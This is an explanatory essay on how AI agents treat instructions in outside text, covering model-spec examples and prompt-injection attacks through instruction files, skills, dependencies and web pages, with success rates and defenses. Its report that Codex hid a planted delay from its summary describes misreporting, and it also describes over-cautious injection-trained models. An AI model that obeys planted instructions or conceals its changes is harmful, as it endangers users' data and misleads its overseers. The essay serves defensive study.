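Text that has no authority to instruct a model can still affect its answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks the model whether a blog comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note telling language models that it is definitely not spam. The model should answer that the comment is spam. An honest commenter would have little reason to write such a note, so the model can treat it as further evidence of spam.

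This approach depends on the model correctly identifying where quoted text begins and ends. OpenAI advises developers to put outside text in a marked block or a structured format such as JSON, because otherwise it may be extremely difficult for the model to tell an injection from the developer's own words. Users rarely mark pasted text this way. In another example, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email summarizing it. The pasted text ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. The model should write the summary, point out the odd request and ask whether the user meant it.

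The authority levels also don't always match who wrote the text. Coding tools often put a project's instruction file in a user message, so an AGENTS.md written by a stranger can have a user's authority.

### When a user lends authority to a file

A coding agent that ignored all tool output would do many jobs badly, so OpenAI lets principals explicitly delegate authority to that output for a limited purpose. In OpenAI's example, a shop called Acme tells its customer service model to follow a customer's written preferences on style but not on substance. The customer's preferences include being thanked for shopping at Acme and being granted any shipping discount they ask for. When the customer requests free shipping, the model should refuse and then thank them for shopping at Acme. OpenAI also counts a reply without the thanks as a violation, so the model can't simply ignore everything the customer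 wrote.

Users can also delegate authority without saying so. If a user asks a coding agent to add a feature, OpenAI expects the agent to follow instructions in AGENTS and README files and in relevant code comments. But some text in a repository may be irrelevant or malicious, so OpenAI describes four ways to respond.

The agent should ignore an instruction that clearly has nothing to do with the task. If a comment in the code of Tidepool, the invented tide-table library, told agents to praise the library on social media, an agent fixing a bug would ignore the comment. The agent should follow an instruction that the user clearly intends and that carries little risk, such as Tidepool's rule to edit stations.csv and run "make stations".

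If the user might want the agent to follow an instruction but doing so could have serious side effects, the agent should ask. A README instruction to delete the local database before testing would be a good reason to ask, since the database might contain the user's only copy of something. In the remaining cases, the agent should make its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption and uncertainty" in its final answer. An agent might do this if two Tidepool files contained different recommended names for a new function.

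These responses depend on both relevance and risk. An instruction can be relevant to the task and still be too dangerous to follow without asking. But OpenAI warns elsewhere in the document that frequently asking users to confirm trivial things could teach them to approve everything automatically.

To judge relevance, the agent should consider which tool returned the text and how much the user probably knows about and controls that text. In OpenAI's rough ranking, an AGENTS.md file checked into the current directory probably deserves more trust than a stray text file in the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

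The ranking makes sense for a user's own project, where someone probably reviewed the AGENTS.md file before adding it. It is less helpful when the user has just copied a stranger's repository, because the stranger's AGENTS.md is then also in the current directory.

An agent could also misread the advice about web pages as a rule never to follow a page's instructions. When a sign-up page requires a confirmation code, the page has no authority of its own, but the user already authorized that step by asking the agent to open an account.

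OpenAI wants developers to tell the model about each tool, including whether the user is likely to see its output and what side effects the tool could have. An agent can take more risks when running an unfamiliar project's install command in a disposable test environment than on the user's own computer.

### The unwanted link and the compromised wiki

In one of OpenAI's examples, the model opens a web page with a message much like the Evil Martians pointer. The message asks "language models visiting this site" to end their answers with a link labeled "Read more". The model should leave the link out because the site may be trying to send the user somewhere malicious. A more complicated instruction of this kind could also trick the model into leaking the user's information.

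The Evil Martians line only offers the agent a cleaner copy of what it is already reading, whereas the "Read more" message is a request to change what the user receives, for the site's benefit. The agent could still link to the site if the user had asked for further reading and it judged the linked page useful.

A page can also offer apparent help in exchange for the user's data. In a third example, a user gives their income and Social Security number and asks about a tax credit. A page offers instant verification to anyone who visits a web address containing both numbers. The model should keep looking for a legitimate source, because just opening that address would send the numbers to whoever runs the site.

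The wiki example is harder because the user has explicitly delegated authority. They ask the model to set up new security measures for their team's accounts by following a page on the company's internal wiki. Alongside the page's genuine advice, an attacker has added instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. OpenAI wants the model to point out these added instructions and ask for confirmation before changing anything.

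The user said to follow the page, but they were expecting their IT department's advice on making the accounts safer. Turning off two-factor authentication would make them less safe, so the request probably doesn't cover that. OpenAI warns that a page may have changed since the user last checked it, and tells the model to ask for confirmation before any potentially harmful action if the instructions' source is unclear.

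An attacker could make a more plausible request. A real IT department might well ask staff to install a new security certificate, and a malicious certificate could let an attacker read their web traffic. The wording of the request alone wouldn't reveal the attack. In a related criticism, Mowshowitz argues that many of the 2026 revision's new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases.

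*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a more ordinary example from the new version, in which an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying if the bank details have changed. The new details might be genuine, and the bill might not contain any suspicious instruction. Because the check depends on what the agent is about to do, it could catch a false account number that a search for injected commands would miss.

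### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, strengthening people's ability to act for themselves, and working with care. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also listed third-party manipulation as one of three main sources of risk. The October 2025 version had mentioned it only as one way a model could end up pursuing the wrong goal.

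A new section explains how the model should use context, including memories, files and tool results. Cornelißen reports that preferences the model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same level or higher. For example, if a user's past projects all used one coding style but the user has just asked for another, the model should use the one requested. The model also shouldn't use information just because it's available, since the information may be out of date or misinterpreted.

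Two changes affect outsiders more directly, and one of them concerns side effects. The October 2025 version had a root-level rule to limit side effects, which included preferring methods that cause little disruption to users and non-users. Mowshowitz notes that this is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. He also reports an assessment from Opus, an Anthropic model, that the change would make no practical difference, given what users could already do. Still, a website owner has somewhat less formal protection against disruption when a user tells an agent not to limit it.

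The revision also tells models not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This would rule out having a second agent do what the first is not allowed to do. Mowshowitz discusses this rule together with those on following the letter and spirit of instructions, so it most naturally covers limits set by a principal. It is less clear whether it covers a website's refusal.

OpenAI kept a root-level rule that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a test. An agent that assumes its surroundings are fake can harm people who never agreed to take part. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police illustrates this risk, although Claude is an Anthropic model and OpenAI's document doesn't apply to it.

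### Anthropic's approach to non-principals

Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should treat instructions from sources other than its principals as information, not as directives in their own right. These sources include other people, other AI agents, and inputs such as documents, search results and tool output. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't simply carry them out. It should take into account that the email contains them when it decides how to act on its principals' guidance.

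Suppose a user forwards Claude a message from their landlord asking for a meter reading by Friday, and tells Claude to deal with it. Claude can draft a reply with the reading because the user wants to satisfy the landlord. If the user had asked only for a summary of the same message, Claude would mention the deadline and send nothing.

Claude generally trusts Anthropic most among its principals, then the business deploying it, then the user. Anthropic stresses that this isn't a strict hierarchy. A business can limit what Claude does for users, for example, but cannot turn Claude against their basic interests.

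Anthropic also wants Claude to be decent and caring toward people it doesn't take instructions from, and to cooperate with them where appropriate while remaining discerning. Claude should not harm or deceive these third parties on a principal's behalf. For example, an agent negotiating the price of a used bicycle can keep its user's spending limit secret, but it shouldn't invent a rival offer to get a lower price.

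### Fixed rank or judgment

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it keeps its models' discretion narrow because benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow the chain of command instead.

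The October 2025 version also forbids models from acting as enforcers of laws or morality. OpenAI instead tells the model to consider the likely wishes of third parties when it interprets an instruction, and some root-level rules protect outsiders directly, including rules on privacy and creators' rights. Anthropic says Claude should also care about the welfare of outsiders for their own sake.

The two approaches would often lead to the same action. For example, the agent that wrote a blog post attacking a matplotlib maintainer would not have met either company's standards. OpenAI requires agents to stay within the scope they have agreed with the user, and gives the example that a model advising someone about a difficult colleague must never message the colleague on its own initiative. Publishing an attack on a maintainer goes well beyond offering code. Under Anthropic's approach, the unfairness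 to the maintainer would also count against the post.

The difference matters more if the user tells the agent to make the post. The scope rule would no longer prohibit it, so an OpenAI model would need another rule covering unfair but lawful criticism in order to object. Claude could object because of the effect on the maintainer, but its behavior would be harder to predict because it would depend on how Claude weighed that effect against the user's freedom to complain.

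A fixed order of authority has a security advantage because a stranger can't gain authority by argument. A model that considers outsiders' interests directly has to consider their reasons too, and an attacker can invent a sympathetic one. But a developer who uses a fixed order has to anticipate which outsiders need protection and write rules for them. OpenAI has moved a little closer to Anthropic on this point. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new value of care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected and respect for relevant social and professional norms.

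### Training a model to keep the order

Besides publishing an order of authority, a developer has to train the model to follow it reliably. Researchers usually call this instruction hierarchy training. One method is to build conversations in which text from different levels conflicts, let the model respond, and reward the responses that follow the higher level. In the spam comment example, the model would be rewarded for answering that the comment is spam. If the conversations are varied enough, the model should learn to apply the same order to messages it has never seen.

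The training also needs harmless instructions. If every instruction in the tool output were an attack, the model could get a perfect score by ignoring all of them, and might then ignore a project's AGENTS.md as well. The Acme example would discourage this shortcut, because the customer's text contains one request the model should follow and one it shouldn't.

OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its production models did "not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Cornelißen reports that the new version repeats the warning. *SpecEval (2025)*, an outside audit, used AI judges to check whether responses from 16 models by six companies followed the developers' published rules. With a judge from the same company, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent compliance and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent. These models are now old, and the scores cover many kinds of behavior, so they don't show how well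 current models handle outside instructions.

The experiments with honest instruction files provide more direct evidence, though none isolates the effect of this training. Agents usually followed a project's advice, even when it was out of date, but four models never obeyed a rule to decline a contribution. Agents thus seem much more likely to follow a stranger's advice about how to do a task than an instruction not to do it.

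### When the user objects to an outsider's refusal

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an article, and the site's robots.txt disallows the agent. The agent mentions this, and the user replies, "Ignore that and open it." Under the October 2025 levels, the user has authority and the robots.txt file does not, so the agent should follow the user's instruction unless a higher-level rule overrides it.

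Outsiders sometimes get their way because OpenAI has adopted a rule that protects them, and their own request adds little. OpenAI has a root-level rule on respecting creators' rights, which users can't override. In one example, a user asks to see a news article and the model replies that it can't bypass paywalls. A system-level rule also requires the model to operate within applicable law, which would cover a license condition that a court would enforce.

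Many requests for restraint have no such rule behind them. A Disallow line may have no legal force over an agent that fetches a single page, and a project's policy against AI contributions may have none either. The new default on social norms could help if people came to see ignoring such requests as bad behavior. But users can override defaults, so it may offer the least protection when the user has already objected.

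Anthropic's constitution gives Claude more reasons to hesitate, including possible harm to the site owner and the relevant standards and policies. It doesn't explain in detail how to weigh these against a user's insistence. Claude might reasonably open one public page for a blind user whose screen reader can't handle the site, but refuse to copy the whole archive for a competitor. Another model trained on the same principles might decide such cases differently.

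A developer can settle some of these disputes before the model is involved, so the model doesn't have to judge how much a stranger's wishes should count. Anthropic has committed to having all its bots respect robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users. If the software keeps to that commitment, a user's objection makes no difference. OpenAI has decided that robots.txt may not apply to its equivalent fetcher. A coding tool's developer could similarly have the software check whether a project has published a policy against AI contributions before letting an agent open a pull request.

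## Planted instructions and the defences against them

Coding tools load AGENTS.md and similar files automatically, often with the same role as the user's own words, and agents usually follow them. An attacker who changes one of these files can influence every later job in that folder, whereas text on a web page works only if an agent visits the page. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* points out that developers also trust these files as ordinary configuration, so they have little reason to read them closely. Security software may also miss a malicious instruction file. Google Cloud notes that an instruction file can affect security without containing any exploit code, because it can influence which tools an agent uses and which files it trusts.

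A tampered instruction file can come with a project the user copies from the internet, or in a pull request that a busy maintainer accepts. A dependency (a package of other people's code that a project uses) can write the file during the build. Users also download ready-made instruction files from sharing sites because writing a good one takes effort.

### Attacks on instruction files

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) showed that an attacker could hide instructions in the two editors' rules files with Unicode characters that a model can read but people can't see. According to SC Media, when the researchers asked for a web page, both editors obeyed such a file and added a script from an outside source without mentioning it in their replies. Six weeks later, GitHub (2025) announced that its website would show a warning on any file with hidden Unicode text.

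A dependency can also replace the whole file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a developer asked Codex to change a greeting in a small program. The program used a malicious library, written by NVIDIA, that created a new AGENTS.md during the build. Codex followed the new file, added a five-minute delay to the program and left the delay out of its summary.

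OpenAI told NVIDIA in August 2025 that it planned no changes, because a malicious dependency can already run code. NVIDIA considers this a fair assessment. Still, the agent put the delay in the project's own code, where it would remain after someone removed the library. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack that Anthropic did block, in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. Cisco had used a malicious package to change Claude Code's own memory files for all projects.

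By May 2026, a year after GitHub introduced its warning, criminals were tampering with instruction files too. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports that the security firm Socket had found more than 34 malicious packages across three package registries, which planted altered CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules files containing invisible instructions. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* adds that the attacker opened pull requests to well-known projects, including LangChain.

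Other attacks use a coding tool's settings and don't require the model to follow planted instructions. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a self-spreading program that reached several repositories in June 2026 through a commit labeled as a dependency update. The commit instead added a malicious program and set five developer tools to run it automatically.

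In July, npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, stopped running packages' installation scripts by default. Yassin and Rapoport (2026) report in *Shai-Hulud’s New Frontier* that less than a month later, another worm was using the settings of editors and AI agents instead. Its code ran when someone opened a repository or started an AI coding session.

Malicious instruction files can also turn up outside repositories. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that the firm Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Most of it looked like ordinary engineering advice, but an instruction near the end told agents to install a malicious package before starting the user's task. Forever's software blocked the installation, and the firm couldn't determine how the file had arrived. When the firm tested the trick, Codex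 ran the attacker's command more than 90 percent of the time. About half of Forever's customers had started a coding agent in their Downloads folder, so the danger extends beyond people who copy strangers' projects.

### How often current models obey

Gadgil and colleagues planted three instructions in the files of an invented user and gave Claude Code and Codex ordinary tasks. One instruction was to add code that would print the user's private login key, supposedly for a license audit. Another was to install an old version of a library with known security flaws, and the third was to recommend a particular credit card. The table shows how often each model complied in ten trials.

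| Planted instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print a private key | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Install a library with known flaws | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Recommend a credit card | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

The two stronger models always refused to expose the key but usually installed the library, probably because projects often require a specific version. GPT-5.2's zero for the library is less reassuring than it looks, because the model accepted the instruction but didn't run the installation. The three rows are not directly comparable because each instruction was in a different file.

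In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a similarly plausible instruction, to replace a popular Python library with a look-alike package. They improved the wording with automated search and measured the effect using harmless packages on a private registry. GPT-5.5, running in an open-source coding tool, imported the look-alike in 98 percent of tasks for one library but only 39 percent for the very widely used NumPy. Across five libraries, the rates were 69 to 98 percent for Cursor and 31 to 59 percent for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6.

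These rates may overstate the risk in everyday work. The researchers turned off the tools' confirmation steps, and most tasks involved writing a new file. When agents had to change existing projects, the attacks' success rate fell to 19 percent.

Wang and colleagues also examined Claude Code's behavior in 87 NumPy tasks. It cited the planted text as a rule and complied in 22 tasks, and identified the text as an attack but complied anyway in three. It recognized the attack and refused in 16. In another 33, it tried to use the look-alike package, found it was not installed and went back to NumPy. Those 33 count as failed attacks, but they might have succeeded if the package had already been installed.

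Within the same coding tool, more capable models tended to be more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues suggest that they follow instruction files more faithfully.

OpenAI reports much lower rates in its own tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks in a user's message worked on GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 percent of the time, and attacks in outside content worked 3.77 percent of the time. The second figure is an average over many kinds of content, including emails and web pages, so it doesn't contradict the higher rates for trusted instruction files. It is also a rate per attempt, so if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about a 54 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

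### Malicious skills

Agents load the description of every installed skill, so an attacker who writes a hostile description can influence jobs that never use that skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites an audit of 42,447 skills in which signs of injection were the most common weakness.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that a single campaign planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, a public registry, and that these made up roughly 20 percent of its contents. The first figure covers several registries and counts only skills whose harmful behavior the researchers confirmed. A user's risk probably depends a lot on where and when they get their skills.

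The attacks are mostly familiar. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyzed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most came from a few big campaigns. Some skills tried to steal passwords and private data, as malicious software packages have long done. Some were more specific to agents, such as a skill whose script rewrote the agent's own prompt.

Automatic screening can catch some of these skills before anyone uses them. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that scores a skill's text and sends suspicious skills to a person for review. The detector isn't designed to find harmful behavior that exists only in the accompanying code. A skill written without bad intentions can also be dangerous if it has more access than it needs, as *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out, so screening only for bad intentions would miss some dangerous skills.

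### When a defense blocks helpful instructions

A defence can fail by letting attacks through or by blocking instructions that the agent needs. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures both problems. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and everyday chores. Each requires the agent to follow at least one helpful outside instruction, such as a shop's request for a one-time password or a message from GitHub to download the latest changes first. The benchmark also includes 560 attack cases, with hostile instructions planted where a real attacker could write, such as in an advertising banner.

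The study tested ten defenses. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, and spotlighting marks outside text with special symbols. ProtectAI, PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 are detectors that screen tool output. Four others restrict what the agent can do. Tool Filter chooses the necessary tools at the start, CaMeL turns the request into a fixed program, Progent adjusts permissions during the job, and DRIFT makes a plan and then checks any departure from it. The tenth, Meta SecAlign, is a separate model trained to resist injection.

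The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack and the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defense | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: successful attacks | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 4.5: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 37.8% | 72% | 0.9% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63% | 31.2% | 70% | 0.4% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 27.6% | 68% | 0.4% |
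| ProtectAI | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1.7% | 13% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 27.2% | 70% | 0.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 1.7% | 17% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 0.8% | 28% | 0.2% |

On GPT-4o, every defense that kept successful attacks below 5 percent also reduced completed tasks to 30 percent or less. Meta SecAlign balanced the two better, completing 55 percent of tasks while 9 percent of attacks succeeded. The model it was built from completed only 10 percent of tasks, and 12 percent of attacks on it succeeded.

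Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the attacks without any added defense, so the strictest defenses prevented very few attacks while stopping the model from doing most of its useful work. But the standard attack in these tests is old, and newer models have probably seen it in training. When the researchers designed attacks for the specific scenarios, 3 percent succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6 percent against GPT-5.1.

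The table shows that Prompt Guard 2 seldom interfered when there was no attack. During attacks, however, the share of tasks GPT-4o completed fell from 60 to 21 percent. When the detector finds an injection, it discards the entire tool result, which often contains information the agent needs. An attacker could therefore use the detector to stop an agent from working without taking control of it.

CaMeL had done well on an older benchmark, AgentDojo, where only 6 of the 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan, whereas every task in AgentDyn does. CaMeL's score of zero may understate how well it can work. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests, explaining that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. Li and colleagues also told all the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so their results don't show how well a defense would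 work if it could refer doubtful steps to a person.

Detectors have a similar problem with instruction files, which consist mostly of instructions even when they are legitimate. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 100 legitimate files and 100 tampered copies. PromptArmor missed 20 percent of the tampered files but wrongly flagged 34 percent of the legitimate ones. PIShield missed 21 percent and wrongly flagged 11 percent. Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel missed almost half of the tampered files, and ProtectAI missed all of them.

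### Reviewing changes

Software struggles to tell good instructions from bad ones, so a project can require a maintainer to approve every change to its instruction files and skills. A careful maintainer might notice an unfamiliar package or an order to hide something from the user. The rule has to depend on which files changed, because a change's title can be misleading, as the Miasma commit's was. Pull request review would also have missed NVIDIA's tampered AGENTS.md at first, because the library created the file on the machine where Codex was working and nobody had submitted it to the project.

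Making hidden characters visible helps reviewers only if they view the file in a tool that shows them. GitHub displays a warning on its website and advises people to open a flagged file in an editor that reveals the characters. Someone whose dependency writes a file directly to their computer may never see that warning. Revealing hidden characters also doesn't help against an attack written in visible text, such as the installation instruction in the Downloads folder.

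Reviewers also get tired and may approve actions out of habit, a concern that NVIDIA, in its security guidance, shares with OpenAI. The company suggests having dedicated security agents check AI-written pull requests before people do, but those agents would also be vulnerable to injection. In the Codex test, the agent followed instructions in the tampered file to add a code comment telling AI summarizers not to mention the delay, and the summary omitted the delay.

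An agent can sometimes alert its user to a planted instruction. In Gadgil and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.7 identified the credit card rule as a likely injection and offered to delete it. Asking first was sensible, since the rule could have been the user's real preference. But when the researchers ran several sessions in a row, the rule was still in the file at the end of nine out of ten trials, and a weaker model might later obey it. GPT-5.2 made another planted instruction, the request for the old library, more prominent by copying it into AGENTS.md.

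### Hashes, signatures and domains

A coding tool can use a hash to catch changes to an instruction file that people miss. When a user approves the file, the tool stores its hash. Before each session, the tool recalculates the hash and, if it has changed, refuses to load the file until the user has reviewed it. This check would have detected NVIDIA's library replacing an approved AGENTS.md. The tool has to keep the hash where the project's code can't write, because otherwise the library could replace both the file and the hash.

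NVIDIA recommends integrity checks of this kind for AGENTS.md. It also recommends pinning dependencies to exact versions, so that a project doesn't automatically pick up a new release that someone has tampered with.

Pinning a file's hash only shows that the file hasn't changed. If the user approved a malicious file, its hash will still match. A hash also covers only one file, and Gadgil and colleagues planted two of their instructions in files that the main file referred to. Most harmless files change too, so users would have to approve many updates.

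A digital signature can reduce that burden. If the Tidepool maintainers sign each version of their AGENTS.md, a tool that already has their public key can accept an update without asking the user again. But the signature is only evidence of who wrote the text and doesn't prove that the text is harmless.

Attackers have already exploited this. Heaton (2026), in *The worm you catch by opening a file*, describes a worm that infected hundreds of npm packages while carrying a valid signature. A later version searched developers' computers for the credentials they use to publish packages. An attacker who steals these credentials may be able to release a malicious package through the project's normal channel, and the package may then pass a signature check.

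A genuine signature doesn't give the signer rights over the user. Suppose the Tidepool maintainers sign a skill instructing agents to upload users' saved locations. The signature is valid and the maintainers mean what they wrote, but they have no authority over that data. A tool could guard against this by accepting their key only for instructions about building and testing Tidepool. But few projects may bother to sign anything, since valid signatures are rare in security.txt files.

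Linking a file to a domain provides weaker proof but requires less work from the file's author. A tool could accept a skill in example.com's name only if it had fetched the skill from that domain over HTTPS. A copy on another site would fail the check, as would a file in a Downloads folder with no record of its source. The check wouldn't help if an attacker had taken over the site. A legitimate site's file can also point to something unsafe. For example, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that llms.txt files on 120 domains contained references nobody had claimed.

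### Limits on what the agent can do

All these checks can fail, so developers also limit the damage an agent can do after it has accepted a bad instruction. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system that stores an agent's permissions separately from the text it reads. CapScope treats AGENTS.md, README files, skills and code comments as untrusted, so an instruction in one of them to run a command can't give the agent permission to run it.

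Commands need the tightest limits because a single command can read passwords, install software and contact other computers. NVIDIA's security guidance requires blocking connections to arbitrary websites. An agent that obeyed an order to steal a password would then have a harder time sending it anywhere. TechRepublic also recommends that ordinary code check every tool call against the user's permissions, and that a person approve payments, data exports and destructive operations.

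Such limits work best when the job doesn't require the harmful action. In NVIDIA's test, Codex added the delay even without internet access, because editing the program was its task. A coding agent may also need to install packages, so its software would need a list of approved packages to block look-alikes. Limits that are too tight also block useful work. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and on long tasks it eventually blocked almost all the useful ones.

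Limits on the model's tools also don't stop a program that the editor or coding tool starts by itself, as in the Miasma attack. A user can contain such a program by running the whole coding tool in an isolated environment with no passwords or keys.

The limits also have to apply in every mode the agent can run in. Backslash Security tested a malicious AGENTS.md file on Codex and reports that a patch has since stopped that particular attack. But it says Codex's safety checks still depend on the mode the user has chosen, and it advises people never to use the unattended mode on a repository they didn't write.

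## Deciding which outside instructions to honor

Limits on an agent's tools reduce the harm a bad decision can do, but the agent still has to decide which outside instructions to follow. Some security researchers treat outside text only as data, even when it contains instructions. OpenAI lets such text carry whatever authority one of the agent's principals has delegated to it. Amazon argues that owners can set terms for their own property whether or not the agent's user agrees.

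### Outside text as data only

The data-only view is common in software that defends agents against injection. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system in which a model reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen. The model receives retrieved text inside tags, with a warning to treat it as data to analyze, not instructions to follow. *AttriGuard* (2026) uses a model to rewrite outside text, turning commands into neutral descriptions and "you" into "the reader" while keeping every name, number and date. The rewriting model must also delete anything presented as a message to an AI assistant, so it would probably remove the harmless Evil Martians pointer.

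The best argument for this view is that no wording can give a stranger authority over an agent. The agent can still act on what outsiders write when it is useful information. For example, it can run "make test" because an AGENTS.md file is good evidence of how a project runs its tests, much as a traveler can follow a sign to the station without taking orders from whoever put it up. Anthropic's constitution similarly says that Claude should treat outsiders' instructions as information.

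The view works less well when the agent's next step depends on someone's permission. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is real, and the email contains no hidden command for a filter to remove. A defense that stopped outside text from influencing any action would block the refund even if the department head had approved it.

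Models trained to distrust outside text can also stop too early. In an example from *RAISED*, a user asks an agent to change a password without further help. The ordinary model fetches the verification code with its tools and makes the change, but a model trained to resist injection stops and asks the user for the code. *RAISED* suggests that the second model's training included too little legitimate guidance.

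Researchers trained models on hostile text and legitimate guidance together. On a standard benchmark, the success rate of attacks on a Gemma model fell from 39.5 to 1 percent, while ordinary task success fell by one percentage point. An existing method gave the same protection but reduced task success by seven points. The attacks were not designed to beat the new training, so a determined attacker might succeed more often. Still, the result supports teaching a model to tell helpful instructions from hostile ones rather than to distrust both.

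Training a model to resist planted commands also doesn't teach it to do only what its user asked. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* tested an email assistant on emails that invited an automatic reply, when the user had asked only for a summary. A Llama model wrongly replied to about half of them, and a version trained to resist injection replied to at least 85 percent.

### Authority delegated by a principal

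Under OpenAI's rules, outside text has no authority by default, but a user can explicitly or implicitly delegate some to it. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes an injection monitor whose rules apply a similar idea. An instruction doesn't count as an injection if the user's task requires it or if it comes from the source the user named. *AlignSentinel* (2026) also distinguishes attacks from helpful suggestions in tool output, such as advice to add print statements when debugging.

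This view matches how people delegate to each other. Someone who asks an assistant to return a parcel expects the assistant to follow the shop's return instructions, but not to sign up for the shop's credit card promoted on the same page.

It is hard to know how far the authority extends. The rule in *AgentWatcher* about named sources extends it too far. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the monitor treats any instruction in that email as harmless. But a request to read an email isn't permission to follow the instructions in it, and an attacker may have taken over Alice's account.

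Models make similar mistakes. In 100 scenarios from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, a colleague's email combined a task the agent could do, such as creating a ticket, with a request to contact someone outside the company, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 percent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. Users can prevent many of these errors by stating what they have not delegated. When the user added one sentence saying that outside messages needed their approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped sending them and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12 percent.

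Experience with a sender also helps models stay within what the user has delegated. Before seeing any other requests from a sender, three models carried out 30 to 36 percent of requests that exceeded that delegation. After seeing the same sender make some proper requests, they carried out 7 to 24.5 percent.

An attacker can also forge the delegation. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both as the email assistant and as the attacker, which kept rewriting its emails until one worked. The assistant sent an unauthorized reply in 96.7 percent of scenarios, often because it mistook an invented quotation for the user's own words. An agent should look for delegation in its principals' messages and verify any outsider's account of what a principal said.

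### Terms set by an owner

Amazon claims authority over AI agents in its store without relying on delegation. In a letter demanding that Perplexity keep its Comet assistant out of the store, Amazon (2025) asserted a provider's "right to monitor AI agents and restrict conduct" that harms the shopping experience. In a public statement, Amazon said shopping agents should "respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate", as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants.

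The best argument for this position is that users can't give an agent permission they don't have. A customer may send a friend to a shop, but the shop can still ask the friend to leave. Perplexity replies that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*.

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet's assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity in August, holding only that this exchange does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. The court did not decide whether the assistant is comparable to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, as Perplexity argued, or does much more, as Amazon replied. It also left open Amazon's right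 to regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon has since relied on those terms. On 20 September 2026, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Muse users saw a popup saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relied on contract law.

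The popup's wording changes the argument slightly by making the customer's own promise the reason for the agent to leave. Few customers will have read that promise. In comments added to McCarthy's post on the ruling, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, warns that if such terms spread, they could create legal risks for people doing ordinary things online. He also asks why the law shouldn't support a refusal as clear as Amazon's, but expects site owners to claim more control than they need.

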